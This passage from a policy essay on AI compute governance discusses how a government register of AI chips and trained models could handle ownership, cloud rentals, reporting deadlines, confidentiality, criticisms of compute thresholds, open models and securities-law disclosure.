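The third rule is the most useful for finding out who could train a large model, and a better form would remove the double counting. The parent would declare 30,000 owned chips and 15,000 rented from the cloud company. The cloud company would declare 60,000 owned chips, including 15,000 rented to the parent. The regulator would add up only the owned chips, for a total of 90,000, and could check the two rental figures against each other. If the parent declared only 5,000 rented chips, the regulator would know to ask about the other 10,000.

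Joint ventures need their own rule. Suppose two companies each own half of a venture with 18,000 H100s, and each has another 5,000 of its own. If parents count only majority-owned subsidiaries, nobody files. If each parent counts half of the venture's chips, each has 14,000 and still nobody files. If shared control is enough to count the whole venture, each has 23,000 and both file. Both would have to name the venture so that the regulator counted its chips only once.

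### Who files

The holder knows most about its own chips but has the most reason to leave some out of its report. Chip sellers know what the holder bought, and data centres and cloud companies know who is using the chips now.

Ansari considers cloud companies' usage and billing records the most immediately available way to monitor compute. Providers already record what type of chips each customer uses, for how many hours, and how much power they draw. These records do not cover chips that companies run on their own premises, and no provider can see what a customer rents from other providers.

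Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% of peak speed, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 70 million H100-hours, so a provider might raise a warning at half that, 35 million. But a customer who divided the run equally among four providers would use 17.5 million with each and set off no warning. To detect this, someone would have to combine the providers' records, as regulators have to do with swaps and foreign bank accounts.

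The safest arrangement is probably for holders to report their totals and for sellers and cloud companies to report large customers. These companies should report even if their own holdings are below the holders' threshold. Otherwise, the parent in the example of the ten subsidiaries could rent its 15,000 chips from five data centres with 3,000 each, none of which would file.

### When reports are due

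Securities law requires most reports after investors have bought their shares, but AI developers arrange computing capacity long before they receive it. Anthropic buys some of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A report on planned holdings could therefore give a regulator time to prepare. It should be separate from the report on actual holdings, because deliveries are often late and plans change.

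Reports on actual holdings also go out of date quickly. A holding that grows 2.6-fold a year grows by about 27% in a quarter and 12% in the 45 days allowed for filing Form 13F. Quarterly reports seem to be the minimum, with an earlier report when a holder first crosses the threshold.

Filers should report their highest holding in the period rather than their average. Suppose a company rents 60,000 H100s for ten days of a 30-day month and none for the rest. Its average is 20,000, just below the threshold of 20,200. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those ten days, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

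### Who can read the reports

Public reports would let outsiders look for mistakes, but they would also expose customers' names and might lead some holders to stay below the threshold, as some short sellers do.

A government could combine public and confidential reporting, as the EU does for short positions. Holders above a low threshold would file confidentially, and the regulator would publish the names and approximate totals of only the largest holders. It could also publish the national total, which outsiders could compare with estimates of chip sales.

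### Can holders report models?

Weights are much harder to track than chips. At two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole a chip. An inspector can therefore confirm that a developer has the model it declared, but not that nobody else has it.

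Fine-tuning can also multiply the number of models that must be reported. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and makes 20 fine-tuned versions, and five customers each make ten more. If the original's training compute counts toward every version, one training run adds 71 models to the register. Heim and Koessler think it impractical to measure the compute again for each version, partly because other companies often do the fine-tuning. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version as a separate model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under that rule, most of the 70 fine-tuned versions would probably not have counted as separate models.

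Published weights need different treatment, since a list of everyone who had downloaded them would be long, incomplete and of little use. A workable rule for models might have three parts:

- A developer reports each training run above a threshold, including the total FLOP and where it took place.
- If the weights are unpublished, the developer also names every organisation that stores a full copy, such as a cloud company, and reports any theft.
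- If the weights are published, the developer reports the release, and people who download them report nothing.

The regulator could compare these reports with the chip register. A developer that had used 70 million H100-hours and declared no model would have to explain what it had used the chips for. But the register would not reveal stolen copies, and it might not reveal a smaller model trained on the answers of a larger one. Ansari lists this method, called distillation, among the ways around compute thresholds.

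### Reports and safety duties

A developer that crosses a threshold may have to file a report, or it may have to run safety tests, secure its weights or get permission to release a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes process regulation, such as registration, from substantive regulation, such as limits on how a developer can deploy a model. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork under a reporting rule, but may have to delay or withdraw a useful product under a substantive one.

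Heim and Koessler see compute as a first filter and generally would not use it to determine which precautions a developer must take. They would allow precautions based on compute if regulators could later remove the ones that proved unnecessary. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal, would have used compute thresholds for both purposes. It would have required registration and performance tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more.

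### Is compute a poor measure of risk?

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objected to the 2024 Commerce proposal. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argue that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little threat, while better models trained with less could be far more dangerous. The center wanted performance-based thresholds that the government would update as models and risks changed.

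Some dangerous models have needed little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a stronger criticism from Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that developers can improve a model after training by changing how they run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that a model below a training threshold might match one above it if given enough computing power when it runs. Ansari suggests that a capability that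 would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers.

This is a serious weakness of thresholds on training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that performance tests can't serve as the first filter, because officials can't test a model before it exists. Officials also can't test a model they don't know about. *Beyond Training* also accepts that training thresholds are useful for initial screening, but not as a complete regulatory system.

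The criticism applies less to a threshold on chips, because running a model for longer also takes chips. A chip register would show who could do this on a large scale. It would not help with tools like MegaSyn or with small models that run on consumer hardware, so governments would need other rules for those.

### What can a stock of chips reveal about its use?

A chip count shows what a company could do with its chips but not how it is using them. Critics could fairly add that the register would mostly list well-known companies, since five US companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute.

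A company might not divide its chips between uses in a fixed way. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource that all its work shares, and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and customers. At most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

Holders could report roughly how they had divided their chips' time among different uses over the previous quarter, and cloud companies could check some of this. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. The register would be more reliable as a list of holders to question than as a record of how they used their chips. That may be enough for a duty to report, but a duty to take safety precautions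 needs more evidence of how the chips are used.

### The burden on open models

The Center for Data Innovation points out that people in different countries may build an open model together informally, without a clear owner. If each of them had to track who had the weights and how they were protected, some would stop contributing. The center asked for adjustments for open models but did not oppose all reporting, saying that data on the industry would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and weaknesses.

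A chip threshold of 20,200 H100s would not affect a volunteer who improves a model on a few rented chips. The duty to report a model could be limited to whoever organised the original training run. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that is usually a company with a very large computing bill. It would be harder to identify who is responsible for a run spread across thousands of volunteers' computers, but such a run would be unusual.

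The objection is stronger against safety duties. Once a developer has published its weights, it can't withdraw them or monitor everyone who uses them, so a duty to do either would in effect ban publication.

### Secrecy and security

Companies understandably object to revealing their computing plans, because a rival could use them to guess when a new model was coming and a supplier could use them to raise its prices. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it redacted the total of some long-term computing commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

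A thief or a hostile government might also try to obtain the register, which would list valuable sites, their tenants and possibly their security arrangements. The bombing of declared nuclear sites in Iran shows that holders have reason to worry about telling an official body where their sites are.

The register would reveal relatively little about the largest sites, because Epoch AI has already found data centres that it thinks contain 46% of the world's AI compute. It would reveal much more about small sites and about which company uses which building. The regulator could reduce the risk by storing addresses separately from names and by inspecting security arrangements on site instead of collecting descriptions of them. Some risk would remain, which is a good reason to collect as little as possible and to set the threshold no lower than necessary.

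### Legal authority

The US plan to register clusters relied on the Defense Production Act and an executive order, and it ended when a new president revoked the order. Companies could also have argued that the Act's power to survey industry did not allow a permanent register with continuing duties. BIS's authority over remote access to chips is uncertain too.

This is an argument for creating the register by law. A legislature could specify who must file and what officials may do with the reports. It would probably find a reporting duty easier to justify than a permit requirement, because companies would remain free to buy and use chips. The law would still have limited reach abroad. If a company's ultimate parent is in another country, the government may have to require the local subsidiary to file for the whole group, and would have difficulty checking the foreign part of the report.

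### Would company disclosures work better?

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from securities law instead of what it calls arbitrary technical thresholds. US listed companies must already disclose material information, which is information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The paper recommends that the SEC explain how this requirement applies to AI and require prompt reports of serious AI incidents. Companies would also describe their AI risks and their dependence on outside suppliers in their annual reports.

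This approach has advantages. The SEC can already enforce its rules through inspectors, courts and penalties, and a test based on actual effects does not go out of date as chips improve. Strauss and colleagues say that disclosures of cyberattacks became faster and easier to compare after a similar SEC rule in 2023. They also found a gap in existing disclosures. Of the AI-related announcements to the SEC whose tone they could classify, about two-thirds were positive, and few discussed safety.

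But investors need different information from a government that is trying to find large stocks of chips. A stock of 20,200 H100s worth $505 million would be 0.025% of the value of a $2 trillion company, so its investors might not care where the chips were. The rules also do not cover government laboratories or most private companies. Strauss and colleagues recognise the problem with private companies and want the law to make more of them report.

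Anthropic, formerly private, is now publicly traded, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports, so its filings show what a large AI developer discloses under securities law. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's filing names four families of chips but does not give the share of each or the total power. Investors can use these figures to judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but a regulator could not use them to work out how many chips it has. OpenAI, which by Epoch AI's estimate uses more compute than any other developer, is still private and does not have to publish even this much.
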